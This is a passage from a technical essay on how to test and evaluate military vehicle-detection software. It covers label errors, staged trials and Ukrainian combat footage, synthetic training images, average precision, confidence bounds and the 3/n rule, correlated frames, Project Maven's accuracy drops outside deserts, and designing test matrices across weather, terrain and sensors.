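The two labellers marked 65 vehicles between them, which leaves about six that neither found. This calculation assumes that every mark is correct and that the two people miss vehicles independently. Both will tend to miss the same well-hidden vehicles, so they probably missed more than six.

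A third, more experienced person can settle the disagreements. Some objects will still be unclear, and the testers should keep them in a separate "cannot tell" group and publish its size. Dropping them without reporting it would leave a test made up of the easy cases.

Labellers also draw different boxes, and this matters most when targets are small. The 7-metre tank that is 13 pixels long at 2 km might fill a box of 13 by 5 pixels. If a second labeller draws a box of the same size two pixels to the right and one pixel lower, the result is:

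overlap = 11 × 4 = 44 pixels

combined area = 65 + 65 − 44 = 86 pixels

intersection over union = 44 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.51

Boxes drawn by two competent people would barely count as agreeing under the usual 0.5 rule, so a detector could fail because its box was slightly different, even if it had made no real mistake. This is another reason to score distant targets by the error in their reported position on the ground.

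Label errors limit how small an error rate a test can establish. Suppose a test of the 1-in-1,000 limit on grave confusions contains 1,000 encounters labelled "ambulance", but five of the vehicles are really armoured personnel carriers. A perfect detector would report those five correctly, but the test would count them as grave confusions and measure an error rate five times the limit. A test of this limit therefore needs labels with an error rate well below 1 in 1,000.

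Developers will reasonably ask the testers to recheck the labels wherever the detector seems to have failed. If the testers recheck only those cases, the score can only go up, because cases where the detector and the labeller made the same mistake still count as successes. A fair recheck also covers a random sample of the apparent successes, and the people doing it should not know what the detector reported.

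Labelling software adds a similar bias. It often proposes boxes from an existing model for people to correct, which saves much work. People are better at correcting a bad box than at noticing a missing one, so vehicles that the existing model misses may stay unlabelled. If the detector under test resembles that model, it will probably miss them too. This bias is tolerable in training data but dangerous in an independent test set, so people should label at least a sample of the test images from scratch.

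### Trials and combat footage

Staged trials give the best ground truth but cover few vehicles and places. In a trial that Dstl announced in December 2022, its staff drove tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers into realistic positions among other vehicles and buildings, in five areas of its range around Salisbury Plain. Thales, MBDA, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Frazer-Nash recorded the military vehicles with visible-light and infrared sensors, sometimes through camouflage and obscurants. The Ministry of Defence owns the images and planned to make them available to other suppliers.

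The five companies kept access to the data to train their own algorithms. This was a sensible way to get detectors built, but the images cannot serve as an independent test of those companies' products. Holding back one of the five areas from training would test a detector against a new background, though still with the same vehicles and in the same part of England. Planners of such a trial should set aside some vehicles, places and days for the testers before any company starts recording.

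Combat footage is far more plentiful. In June 2026, the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence added a collection of Ukrainian drone video to its library, according to *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Automating Drones* (Kertai, 2026) describes the collection as more than 500,000 hours of footage, with labels for objects, vehicle classes and activity on the ground. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that NATO and Ukrainian users can obtain it.

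One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to see all the video once. The labels must therefore come from a very large workforce, from software, or from samples of the video. RBC-Ukraine describes the labelling and checking so far as "preliminary". That may be good enough for training, but a tester would want to know who checked which parts and how often the checkers disagreed.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million labelled frames, mainly from the country's DELTA battle-management system. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign state with access to the platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). British companies work inside a secure area and cannot download the images. The same arrangement would suit independent testing well, because the ministry could keep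 some frames out of the training pool, run each company's detector on them inside the secure area, and return only the scores.

Real footage has an advantage over staged scenes because it shows damaged vehicles, improvised armour, smoke and bad camera work as they occur, and it keeps changing with the war. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) contrasts Ukraine's constant updates with the satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets that Western developers use. Ukraine delays releasing the frames on the Avengers platform to protect its soldiers, so even this collection lags somewhat behind conditions at the front.

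Combat footage has a serious weakness as test evidence. Testers did not place the vehicles and have no complete list of them, so any recall figure covers only the targets that labellers noticed. Drone crews also fly where they expect to find targets and point the camera at them, which makes targets more common in the footage than on the ground. Precision measured on such footage will be too high for a system that scans empty countryside, for the reason shown in the base-rate example. An enemy could also plant misleading pictures in any widely shared collection.

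Missing ground truth also affects the best-known performance figure from the war. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, quotes the Ukrainian Defence Ministry as saying that systems trained on battlefield data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. To calculate a share of all enemy targets, the ministry would need to count the ones that neither software nor people had noticed. The 70% is more plausibly a share of the targets that somebody eventually found. It is an encouraging sign that the systems are useful, but an assurance case should not report it as recall.

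### Synthetic images for training

Developers can also make their own images. At the US Military Academy, Felter, Sustaita and Starling compared two ways of doing this (*Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, 2024, in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, ITEA). They filmed virtual tanks, mostly American M1 Abrams, in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and added clips that other people had made with the same engine. They also used ChatGPT to write about 1,000 descriptions of tanks seen from the air and fed these to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They discarded pictures with obvious errors, but kept some generated images of tanks with no main gun. This left 1,254 game-engine images and 810 generated ones.

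The real images, mostly drone pictures from the war in Ukraine, were split into 508 for training, 193 for validation and 183 for testing. The team trained a small YOLO detector on each collection separately, on real and synthetic images mixed, on real images followed by synthetic ones, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. They scored the results by mean average precision, which combines precision at all levels of recall into one number between 0 and 1. A predicted box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with a labelled box was at least 0.5.

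Mixing real and synthetic images worked best, with test scores of 0.719 and 0.700 for the two kinds of synthetic image. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards came close, at 0.716 and 0.695. Felter and colleagues put the gain over real images alone at roughly 10%. Training only on synthetic images did poorly. Training on real images first and synthetic ones afterwards brought no significant improvement, probably because the last stage adjusted the detector to the look of the synthetic tanks.

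The experiment is decent evidence that synthetic images can help when real ones are scarce, but weak evidence about which kind of synthetic image is better. Game-engine images did better on the test set and generated ones on the validation set, and with fewer than 200 images in each set, differences of 0.02 could easily be chance. The team selected the test images at random, and the described method includes no step to keep frames from one video in the same set. Frames from the same video may therefore appear in more than one set, which would make all of the scores too high as estimates for new places. A score of 0.72 also doesn't mean that 72% of reports would be right, because that share depends on the threshold for sending a report and on how common tanks are.

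### Synthetic images as test evidence

The two sources differ on whether to test with synthetic images. Felter and colleagues used only real images for validation and testing, because a score on synthetic images would measure performance on synthetic images. The Department of Defense allows real data, synthetic data or both in the independent test set. The difference matters because a good test on real images can reveal the harm done by a flawed training image, such as a tank without a gun that teaches the detector something wrong. If the test images are flawed, that harm may go unnoticed.

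Synthetic scenes are still useful in testing. Their labels are exact because the software that draws a vehicle records which pixels belong to it. Testers can change one thing at a time, such as the angle of the sun, and can generate images of thousands of armoured ambulances, far more than any army would lend them. If the detector mistakes many of these for personnel carriers, the testers know which real pictures to look for next.

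A pass on rendered images is harder to interpret. Felter and colleagues found that smoke, bad weather and poor picture quality, all common in their real photographs, were difficult to reproduce, so a detector might find every rendered tank simply because the images are too clean. Rendering also creates a new route for leakage, because a detector trained and tested on images from the same game engine may have learned how that engine draws tanks.

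Before testers count results from synthetic images towards an error rate, they should photograph some real scenes, rebuild the same scenes in software and compare the detector's results image by image. If the detector finds 85% of the real vehicles and 86% of the rendered ones, but misses different vehicles in each set, the agreement in the totals is mostly luck. Close agreement on individual vehicles would justify some trust in rendered scenes of the same kind, but not in rendered snow scenes if all of the real photographs were taken in summer.

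## Measuring error rates and how many tests are needed

Once testers have a requirement, a withheld test set and reliable labels, they can run the detector and count its errors. The error rate they measure depends on the scoring rules, and its strength as evidence depends on how many independent chances the detector had to fail.

### From boxes to average precision

A scoring program processes the detections from highest to lowest confidence score. For each one, it looks for a ground-truth box of the same class that overlaps the detection by the required amount and has no match yet. If it finds one, the detection is a true positive. Otherwise it is a false positive, even if it lies on a tank that an earlier detection matched.

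Military testers often exclude some cases from scoring. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes "don't care" objects, such as calibration panels, which count neither for nor against the detector. Testers may also excuse misses of targets that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. Such exclusions are reasonable if they follow the operating envelope and testers write them down before the test, since testers who add them afterwards can excuse almost any miss.

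In the example below, the test images contain five tanks and the detector produces eight detections. Each row gives the precision and recall with the sending threshold set at that row's score.

| Confidence score | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | True positive | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.91 | True positive | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.84 | False positive | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
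| 0.77 | True positive | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.62 | False positive | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.55 | True positive | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.41 | False positive | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.30 | False positive | 4/8 = 50% | 4/5 = 80% |

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. The curve zigzags because precision drops with each false positive and usually rises with the next true positive. The detector never found the fifth tank, so no threshold gives a recall above 80%.

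Average precision is the area under this curve. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, set out the usual calculation. It smooths the zigzag by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the best precision at that level or any higher one. In the example, this gives a precision of 1.00 up to 40% recall, 0.75 up to 60%, 0.67 up to 80%, and zero beyond that:

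average precision = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.68

A common variant uses the curve's values at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall and gives 0.71 for the same eight detections. The required overlap usually affects the result more, so the name often includes it. AP50 requires an intersection over union of 0.5, and AP75 requires 0.75. Another version averages the results for ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean average precision is the mean over all classes, but some publications also average over overlap thresholds and use the same name. A buyer should ask which version a supplier is quoting.

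### What a high mean can hide

Suppose a detector has an average precision of 0.95 for tanks, 0.94 for personnel carriers, 0.93 for lorries, 0.92 for self-propelled guns and 0.31 for armoured ambulances. The mean of 0.81 looks respectable despite the poor result for ambulances. The most important fact is whether the detector misses ambulances or labels them as personnel carriers, and even the separate ambulance figure does not show this. A confusion matrix does, because it is a table of how often objects of each true class received each label.

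A high recall for a single class can also mask poor recall on some targets within it. If a test contains 900 large, close tanks and 100 distant ones less than 15 pixels long, a detector that finds 96% of the close tanks and 30% of the distant ones has an overall recall of 89%. Yet it misses most of the distant tanks, which may be the ones a reconnaissance unit most wants to know about.

Average precision can also hide poor results at the threshold the system will use. One detector might have perfect precision up to 80% recall but find no more targets at any threshold, while another has 80% precision at every level of recall. Both would have an average precision of 0.80, but only the second could meet a requirement for 90% recall, and only the first could meet one for 95% precision. *Definitions and Performance Measures* adds that a threshold chosen on one set of images may perform differently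 on new ones.

Average precision is still useful during development, because engineers can compare versions of a detector without first agreeing on a threshold, but it is a poor basis for acceptance. Schachter (2020) notes in *Automatic target recognition* that researchers usually test their own systems for papers and conference talks, whereas deployment decisions normally rest on independent tests, blind laboratory tests and field trials.

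Average precision is also a poor measure of position errors when the required overlap is low. To find which detector metrics predict such errors further down a system, Karlson and colleagues fed 955 detections of a drone into a computer simulation of a gun turret and measured the distance between the centres of each detected box and the true one. This distance had a correlation of −0.67 with intersection over union and only −0.29 with the confidence score, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The distance accounted for nearly all of the variation in the turret's final pointing error, so a metric that predicts one should also predict the other.

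They also sorted most of the detections into five groups by overlap (intersection over union). AP50 was 0.99 or 1.0 for four of the groups, although their mean overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. AP averaged over ten overlap thresholds rose from 0.34 to 0.91 across the same four groups, so it still distinguished good boxes from mediocre ones.

The contrast between the two correlations is less useful than it looks. Intersection over union and centre error both compare the same two boxes, so some correlation between them is inevitable, and neither can be calculated in the field, where nobody has drawn the true box. The confidence score is available in the field, but 79% of the scores in the study were 0.8 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Karlson and colleagues also tested the detector on its training images, so its errors on new images would probably be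 larger.

### Frames, encounters and hours

Average precision normally treats every frame as a separate test. A tank that appears in 300 frames counts as 300 targets, which can make recall badly misleading. Suppose that nine tanks cross the camera's view in two seconds each, at 30 frames per second, and a tenth stays parked in view for a minute. The detector finds the parked tank in every frame and misses the other nine completely:

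recall per frame = 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 9 × 60) ≈ 77%

recall per encounter = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

Recall per frame can also understate how well the system performs. A detector that finds each of ten tanks in every third frame has a recall per frame of 33%, but the system may still report all ten, because a tracker needs only a few detections to follow a vehicle. Recall per encounter is the more relevant measure because the recipient gets one report per vehicle.

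To score by encounter, testers have to decide how long a tank can disappear behind a barn before its return counts as a new encounter. They also need a rule for duplicate reports. If the tracker loses a tank twice and the system sends three reports, all three are valid, but the recipient may conclude that there are three tanks. The simplest solution is to count duplicates separately and give them their own limit.

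False detections per frame are just as hard to interpret. At 30 frames per second, one false detection in every 10,000 frames amounts to about 11 an hour, or 43 in a four-hour mission. The example requirement allows two false reports per mission. A tracker that discards objects seen in only one frame might remove nearly all of the 43, or they might all come from one rock and lead to a single false report. The number of false reports can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone, so testers have to run the complete system on continuous video and count the reports it produces.

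False alarms per hour are easy to understand, but an hour over an empty field is a much easier test than an hour over a village full of farm machinery. A rate per square kilometre doesn't solve this, because *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that the ground area in view can't be determined for a camera that looks forward instead of down. Researchers have tried to calculate how cluttered a scene is, but the chapter argues that this is circular, because software would have to tell targets from other objects to measure clutter reliably. A practical substitute is to report the hours and the false reports separately for each kind of terrain.

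### Confidence intervals and the 3/n rule

If the system reports 90 of 100 encounters, its measured recall is 90%, but another 100 encounters would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The exact binomial interval uses the probability of each possible count instead of the usual bell-curve approximation. If a detector finds 90 of 100 targets, the interval for its recall runs from 82% to 95%. A detector with recall at the lower limit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 90 or more, and one with recall at the upper limit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 90 or fewer. The bell-curve method works tolerably here but fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly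 implies that recall is certain to be 100%.

A measured recall of 90% does not establish that the true recall is at least 90%. If the buyer wants 95% confidence that it is, the system can miss at most 4 of 100 encounters. This limit protects the buyer, but it also fails many detectors that meet the requirement. A detector with a true recall of 92% would pass only about 9% of the time, and one with a true recall of 97% about 82% of the time. To be likely to pass, a supplier needs either a detector that is much better than required or a larger test.

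For rare errors, a shortcut gives the size of the test. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Zero errors in 300 trials support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. They do not show that the rate is zero or that it is close to 1%. Making the same claim with 99% confidence requires about 460 trials without an error.

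Showing that the system meets the example requirement of at most 1 grave confusion in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free encounters with ambulances, buses and other listed vehicles. Showing that it meets the false-positive rate of 0.0238% from the base-rate example takes about 12,600 error-free trials with non-targets. Each error increases the number of trials needed.

| Errors seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.024% |
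|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 12,600 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 19,900 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 26,400 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 44,200 |

A test that allows no errors is the shortest, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector whose true rate of grave confusions is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 encounters. A longer test that permits one or two errors is fairer to the supplier. Testers should fix the length and the permitted number of errors beforehand, because a supplier who can keep adding trials until the results meet the requirement will pass too often.

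The same rule works for time. If false reports occur independently, a test of T hours with no false reports shows that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. A limit of two per four-hour mission is 0.5 per hour, so six hours without a false report would be enough to show that the average meets it. But a system that averages two false reports per mission will produce three or more in about a third of its missions. If the buyer wants 95% of missions to stay within the limit, the average has to be about 0.8 per mission, and the test has to run for about 15 hours without a false report. The requirement should therefore state whether its limit is an average.

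Very low false alarm rates are impossible to confirm in practice. *Definitions and Performance Measures* concludes that, to confirm a limit of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish what was present in an area nearly the size of Connecticut (about 14,000 square kilometres). Even the 3,000 square kilometres that the 3/n rule gives as a minimum would be far beyond most test budgets.

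Kerekes (2008) urges remote-sensing researchers to be cautious about conclusions from small samples, and notes that some published statistical tools run into numerical problems at false-alarm rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Kerekes also criticises the habit of calculating a confidence interval for either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate while ignoring the other. If two independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that both do is about 90%. A requirement that sets limits on recall, false reports, delay and grave confusions needs more evidence than any one limit would need alone.

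### Correlated frames

Independence is the weak point of these calculations. Consecutive frames show the same tank against the same hedge, so a detector that fails on one will probably fail on the next. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

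Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and r is the correlation between results within a clip. If r is 0, the frames in a clip are as independent as frames from different clips. If r is 1, the detector gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong.

Take a test with 60 clips of 300 frames each, 18,000 frames in all, and a correlation of 0.5:

effective sample size = 18,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.5) ≈ 120

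If the detector made no errors, a tester who treated the 18,000 frames as independent would put the error rate below 0.017%. With an effective sample of 120, the bound is 2.5%, about 150 times higher. Even a weak correlation (r = 0.1) reduces the effective sample to about 580.

Longer clips barely increase the effective sample size. Doubling each clip to 600 frames leaves it at about 120, while doubling the number of clips raises it to about 240. A team with limited flying time should therefore record many short encounters with different vehicles in different places.

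The formula assumes that every pair of frames in a clip has the same correlation, although frames a second apart usually resemble each other more than frames ten seconds apart. It also needs a value for r, which testers cannot estimate from a test in which the system made no errors. They can use a value from a similar test, or assume that r is 1 and count each clip once. In the example, counting each clip once gives 60 trials and a bound of 5%.

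Scoring by encounter removes the correlation between frames, but encounters can also be correlated. Suppose testers drive six ambulances past the camera 500 times each to get the 3,000 encounters for the limit on grave confusions. If the correlation between passes of the same ambulance is only 0.1, those encounters provide as much evidence as about 59 independent ones, which supports a claim of roughly 1 in 20. Few armies could arrange thousands of independent encounters with ambulances. A buyer may have to accept a weaker claim, such as 1 in 100 from 300 independent encounters, and restrict how the forces use the reports.

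None of this corrects for a biased selection of test conditions, because a confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw.

### Weighting results by expected use

Even tests that cover a good range of conditions rarely include them in the same proportions as in the field. Testers can correct for this with an operational profile, a list of the conditions the system will meet and how often it will meet each. They measure the error rate in each condition, multiply it by that condition's expected share, and add up the results.

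The table gives invented results for one detector used on a drone that can fly close and on a mast that mostly watches distant ground.

| Distance | Encounters missed in the test | Expected share, drone | Expected share, mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 m | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 m | 6% | 40% | 30% |
| 1,500 to 2,000 m | 25% | 20% | 60% |

misses on the drone = 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% + 0.2 × 25% = 8.2%

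misses on the mast = 0.1 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%

The drone meets a requirement for 90% recall and the mast does not, although both use the same detector and the same test results. A simple average of the miss rates at the three distances would give 11%, which is wrong for both. These figures are also only central estimates. If the 25% comes from 5 misses in 20 encounters, its exact interval runs from 9% to 49%, and the mast's miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 31% from this uncertainty alone. Testers can use the profile to decide where to spend their next flying hours.

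Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop this idea for image classifiers. Two of the co-authors work at Dstl. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how likely the next input is to fall into each cell, and tests how often the model errs on small random variations of an input there. The sum of these error rates, each weighted by the likelihood of its cell, is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. Photographs have far too many possible pixel combinations for this, so another neural network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the method tests only a sample of cells.

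The method adds information about robustness that a plain test score lacks, but it needs strong assumptions. In a demonstration with points on a square, it estimated an error rate of 0.49%, whereas the ordinary test set gave 1.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness to small changes. The treatment of cells without data may also contribute, because the method took the model's own majority answer there as the truth, so a model that was consistently wrong in such a cell would appear to be right. In their image case studies, they removed pictures with more than one labelled object when setting the cell size, which would exclude many battlefield scenes. Classification is also easier to score than detection, because the object is already in the picture and nobody has to count the objects the model missed.

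A more general objection is that nobody knows the operational profile of a future war. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced data because they do not know the proportions or because they expect them to change. An enemy who learns that a detector struggles with half-hidden tanks will hide more of them. Weighting can also obscure rare but serious errors. For example, if ambulances make up 0.1% of encounters, getting every one wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. Testers should publish the unweighted result for each condition alongside the weighted total, try several plausible profiles, and keep the separate limits on grave confusions.

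### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics can shorten a test by using what the testers already know. They express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and update it with the new results. This gives the probability that the error rate is below the limit, given the prior and the data, which is easier to use than a confidence interval.

Suppose an earlier trial included 4,000 independent encounters with protected vehicles and no grave confusions, but on different terrain. A tester might decide that each old encounter is worth a quarter of a new one. The old trial then counts as about 1,000 error-free encounters, and the tester needs only 2,000 new ones to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. The number of new encounters needed would range from none, if the old trial got full weight, to 3,000, if it got no weight.

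The arithmetic is correct, but the discount is a judgement, and here it determines whether the new trial needs 3,000 encounters or none. Dong and colleagues consider suitable prior knowledge hard to gather for machine learning. It can also mislead. In Project Maven, every update to one detector had been an improvement until one made it worse, and a prior based on the earlier record would have favoured that update.

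Dong and colleagues also object that methods without a prior need a very large sample because the number of possible images is enormous. This objection is weaker, because the 3/n rule holds however many images are possible, provided the trials are independent random draws from the intended use. The difficulty is obtaining such draws, and a prior does not remove it.

Buyers are most tempted to rely on earlier evidence for the most serious confusions, where it may not be feasible to test thousands of independent encounters. If a buyer does rely on it, then before the new trials begin, someone other than the supplier should decide how much to discount it. The test results should include the error-rate bound calculated from the new encounters alone.

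## Testing across weather, terrain, viewing angle and sensor

An error rate measured on a summer test range may not hold on a winter battlefield. The Binghamton landmine study could not separate the effect of a new place from that of a new sensor. To state an operating envelope, testers need to know how much each condition reduces performance, alone and in combination.

### Why the picture gets worse

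The number of pixels on a target falls with the square of the distance. With the camera from the earlier example, a tank covers about 13 by 5 pixels at 2 km but only about 6.5 by 2.5 at 4 km. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017) tested software on drone footage of cows and people and found that the drone's height affected accuracy more than any other variable. Below about 80 metres, average accuracy was at least 70%, give or take 10 percentage points depending on the background. Most of the animals that the software wrongly rejected at these heights were huddled together, which suggests that software may also wrongly reject vehicles parked close together.

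The viewing angle changes which parts of a vehicle the camera sees. A drone 300 metres up and 1 km away looks down at about 17 degrees and sees a tank's wheels, tracks and gun in profile. At the same height but 300 metres away, it looks down at 45 degrees and sees much more of the roof and engine deck. A detector trained mostly on one view may do badly with the other, as the US Air Force found with an experimental detector.

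Time of day affects visible and thermal cameras differently. A low sun casts long shadows that change a vehicle's outline in a visible image. A thermal camera records differences in heat, so a tank that has just been driving stands out at night. A cold tank can almost disappear around dawn and dusk, when it and the ground reach the same temperature.

Snow on the ground makes the background different from the one the detector was trained on and may cover part of the vehicle. Falling snow, dust and smoke reduce contrast. Thermal cameras see through some kinds of dust and smoke better than visible-light cameras do, but armies also use smoke that blocks both. Hedges and buildings partly hide vehicles even when nobody is trying to conceal them.

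Motion blur depends on how fast the camera turns and how long each exposure lasts. The example camera spreads 10 degrees over 640 pixels. If it turns at 10 degrees per second with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the blur is:

movement during the exposure = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 degrees

blur = 0.1 ÷ (10 ÷ 640) ≈ 6 pixels

This is about half the length of the tank at 2 km. Exposures get longer as the light fades, so images taken at dusk have more blur as well as less contrast.

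Video compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a small target's image. An onboard detector usually receives frames before compression, but testers often work with stored, compressed video. A test on such video may be harder than real use, or easier if compression has also removed noise that the live camera produces.

A new camera can change resolution, noise, colours and processing at once. Even a software update that sharpens the picture changes the detector's input, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The number of cameras also matters. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on vessels with a single camera.

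### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar recognition researchers have long separated tests under familiar conditions from tests under changed ones. Much of their work uses MSTAR, a collection of vehicle images that American military research agencies released in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected as an aircraft flies past. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), MSTAR contains more than 8,000 target images, taken at several angles between 15 and 45 degrees.

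Under the standard operating condition, the training and test images come from similar conditions, whereas under an extended operating condition they differ in some way. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) groups the differences into changes in the sensor (such as its angle or noise level), the target (such as a different version of the same vehicle) and the environment (such as a new scene or an obstruction). Ross and Mossing (1999), who described how the MSTAR programme evaluated its software, used "extensibility" to mean performance beyond the training conditions.

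A typical experiment trains on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and tests at steeper angles. In *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), a network trained this way recognised more than 94% of vehicles at 30 degrees. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses test images at 15, 30 and 45 degrees, which tests the same program on both small and large changes of angle.

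These percentages do not apply to a battlefield camera. Each MSTAR target image is a small crop with a vehicle in the middle, so the program only has to name the vehicle, not search a landscape for it. The 94% therefore does not measure false alarms on empty ground.

The labels "standard" and "extended" have also become less informative with use. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, found that researchers had devised so many versions of the standard and extended tests that their algorithms could no longer be compared directly. A supplier who reports success under "extended conditions" may have changed the angle by 2 degrees or by 28. The distinction is still useful for camera detectors, provided testers state what changed and by how much for each result.

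### Project Maven's accuracy outside the desert

The best-known accuracy figures for a military detection system date from 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary, credits these figures to Bloomberg, which published Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that year. The summary adds that Maven's training data came mainly from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

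The figures are old, and they were hard to interpret even when new. "Correct about 60% of the time" could refer to recall or to precision, which call for different remedies. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also considered the comparison unfair, because software can search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it finds.

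*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, according to Manson's interview, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30% because the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the algorithms, which took time.

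In Ukraine, the snow, the damaged vehicles and perhaps the sensor all differed from the training data, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to snow alone. In the Philippines, Manson says the objects changed along with the background, so the drop there cannot be attributed to the background alone. Still, the repeated drops are strong evidence that a success rate measured in one region should not be assumed to hold in another.

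The review also reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching an area 10 km by 10 km would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them.

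Nearly all of these figures come from one journalist's interviews, without published test plans or sample sizes. Kraus says people in the project may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. That would more likely make the figures too flattering than too harsh, although some of the people Manson interviewed opposed the project.

Official descriptions are more positive. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, published by NGA, the American intelligence agency that now runs much of Maven, lists among the agency's achievements improving the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This may be true for many tasks, but a buyer would need to know where, in what weather and against which analysts the models were tested, because a system that matches people on average can still fail in snow.

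Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, goes further in *Sensing the Threat* and argues that computer vision is mature and that the remaining problem is adoption. The argument is good for wide-area monitoring, where an analyst can discard a wrong detection, but weaker for reports that lead directly to an attack. The paper itself says that targeting-grade outputs need validation "across sensors, conditions, and time", and that telling a T-72 from a T-90 takes finely labelled data that quickly go out of date.

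### Building a test matrix

A test matrix lists the conditions that may affect the detector and the levels at which testers will try each one. The matrix below is an invented example for a drone system.

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Distance | 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 m |
| Angle below the horizontal | 10°, 30°, 50° and 80° |
| Light | Noon, overcast, low sun, dusk |
| Air | Clear, falling snow, dust, smoke |
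| Ground | Grass, bare soil, snow cover, village |
| Camera | Four approved models |

Six factors with four levels each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing each combination ten times would take 40,960 encounters, far too many for a live trial. Testers can exclude impossible combinations, such as a dust cloud over deep snow, but thousands remain.

Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it misses interactions between factors. In the invented results below, each cell has the same number of encounters.

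| | 500 m | 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% recall | 90% recall |
| Falling snow | 90% recall | 30% recall |

From a baseline of clear air at 500 metres, changing only the distance or only the weather lowers recall by 5 points, but changing both lowers it to 30%. A tester who varied one factor at a time would not expect so large a drop. The overall average of 76% would also mislead, as would separate averages for weather, because the 60% for falling snow does not describe recall at either distance. Wherever testers find an interaction, they should therefore publish the result for each combination as well as the overall average and the result for each factor.

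A designed experiment varies several factors at once according to a plan, so that a statistical model can separate their effects. If each factor acts independently, the model for the six-factor matrix has 19 unknown numbers, one for the starting condition and three for each factor. Allowing every pair of factors to interact adds 135 more. Estimating all 154 requires at least 154 different combinations, less than 4% of the full matrix. This smaller set is enough only if interactions among three or more factors are unimportant.

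Combinatorial testing has a simpler aim, which is to try every pair of levels at least once. Take three factors with two levels each. There are eight combinations, but these four cover every pair:

| Test | Air | Distance | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Near | A |
| 2 | Clear | Far | B |
| 3 | Snow | Near | B |
| 4 | Snow | Far | A |

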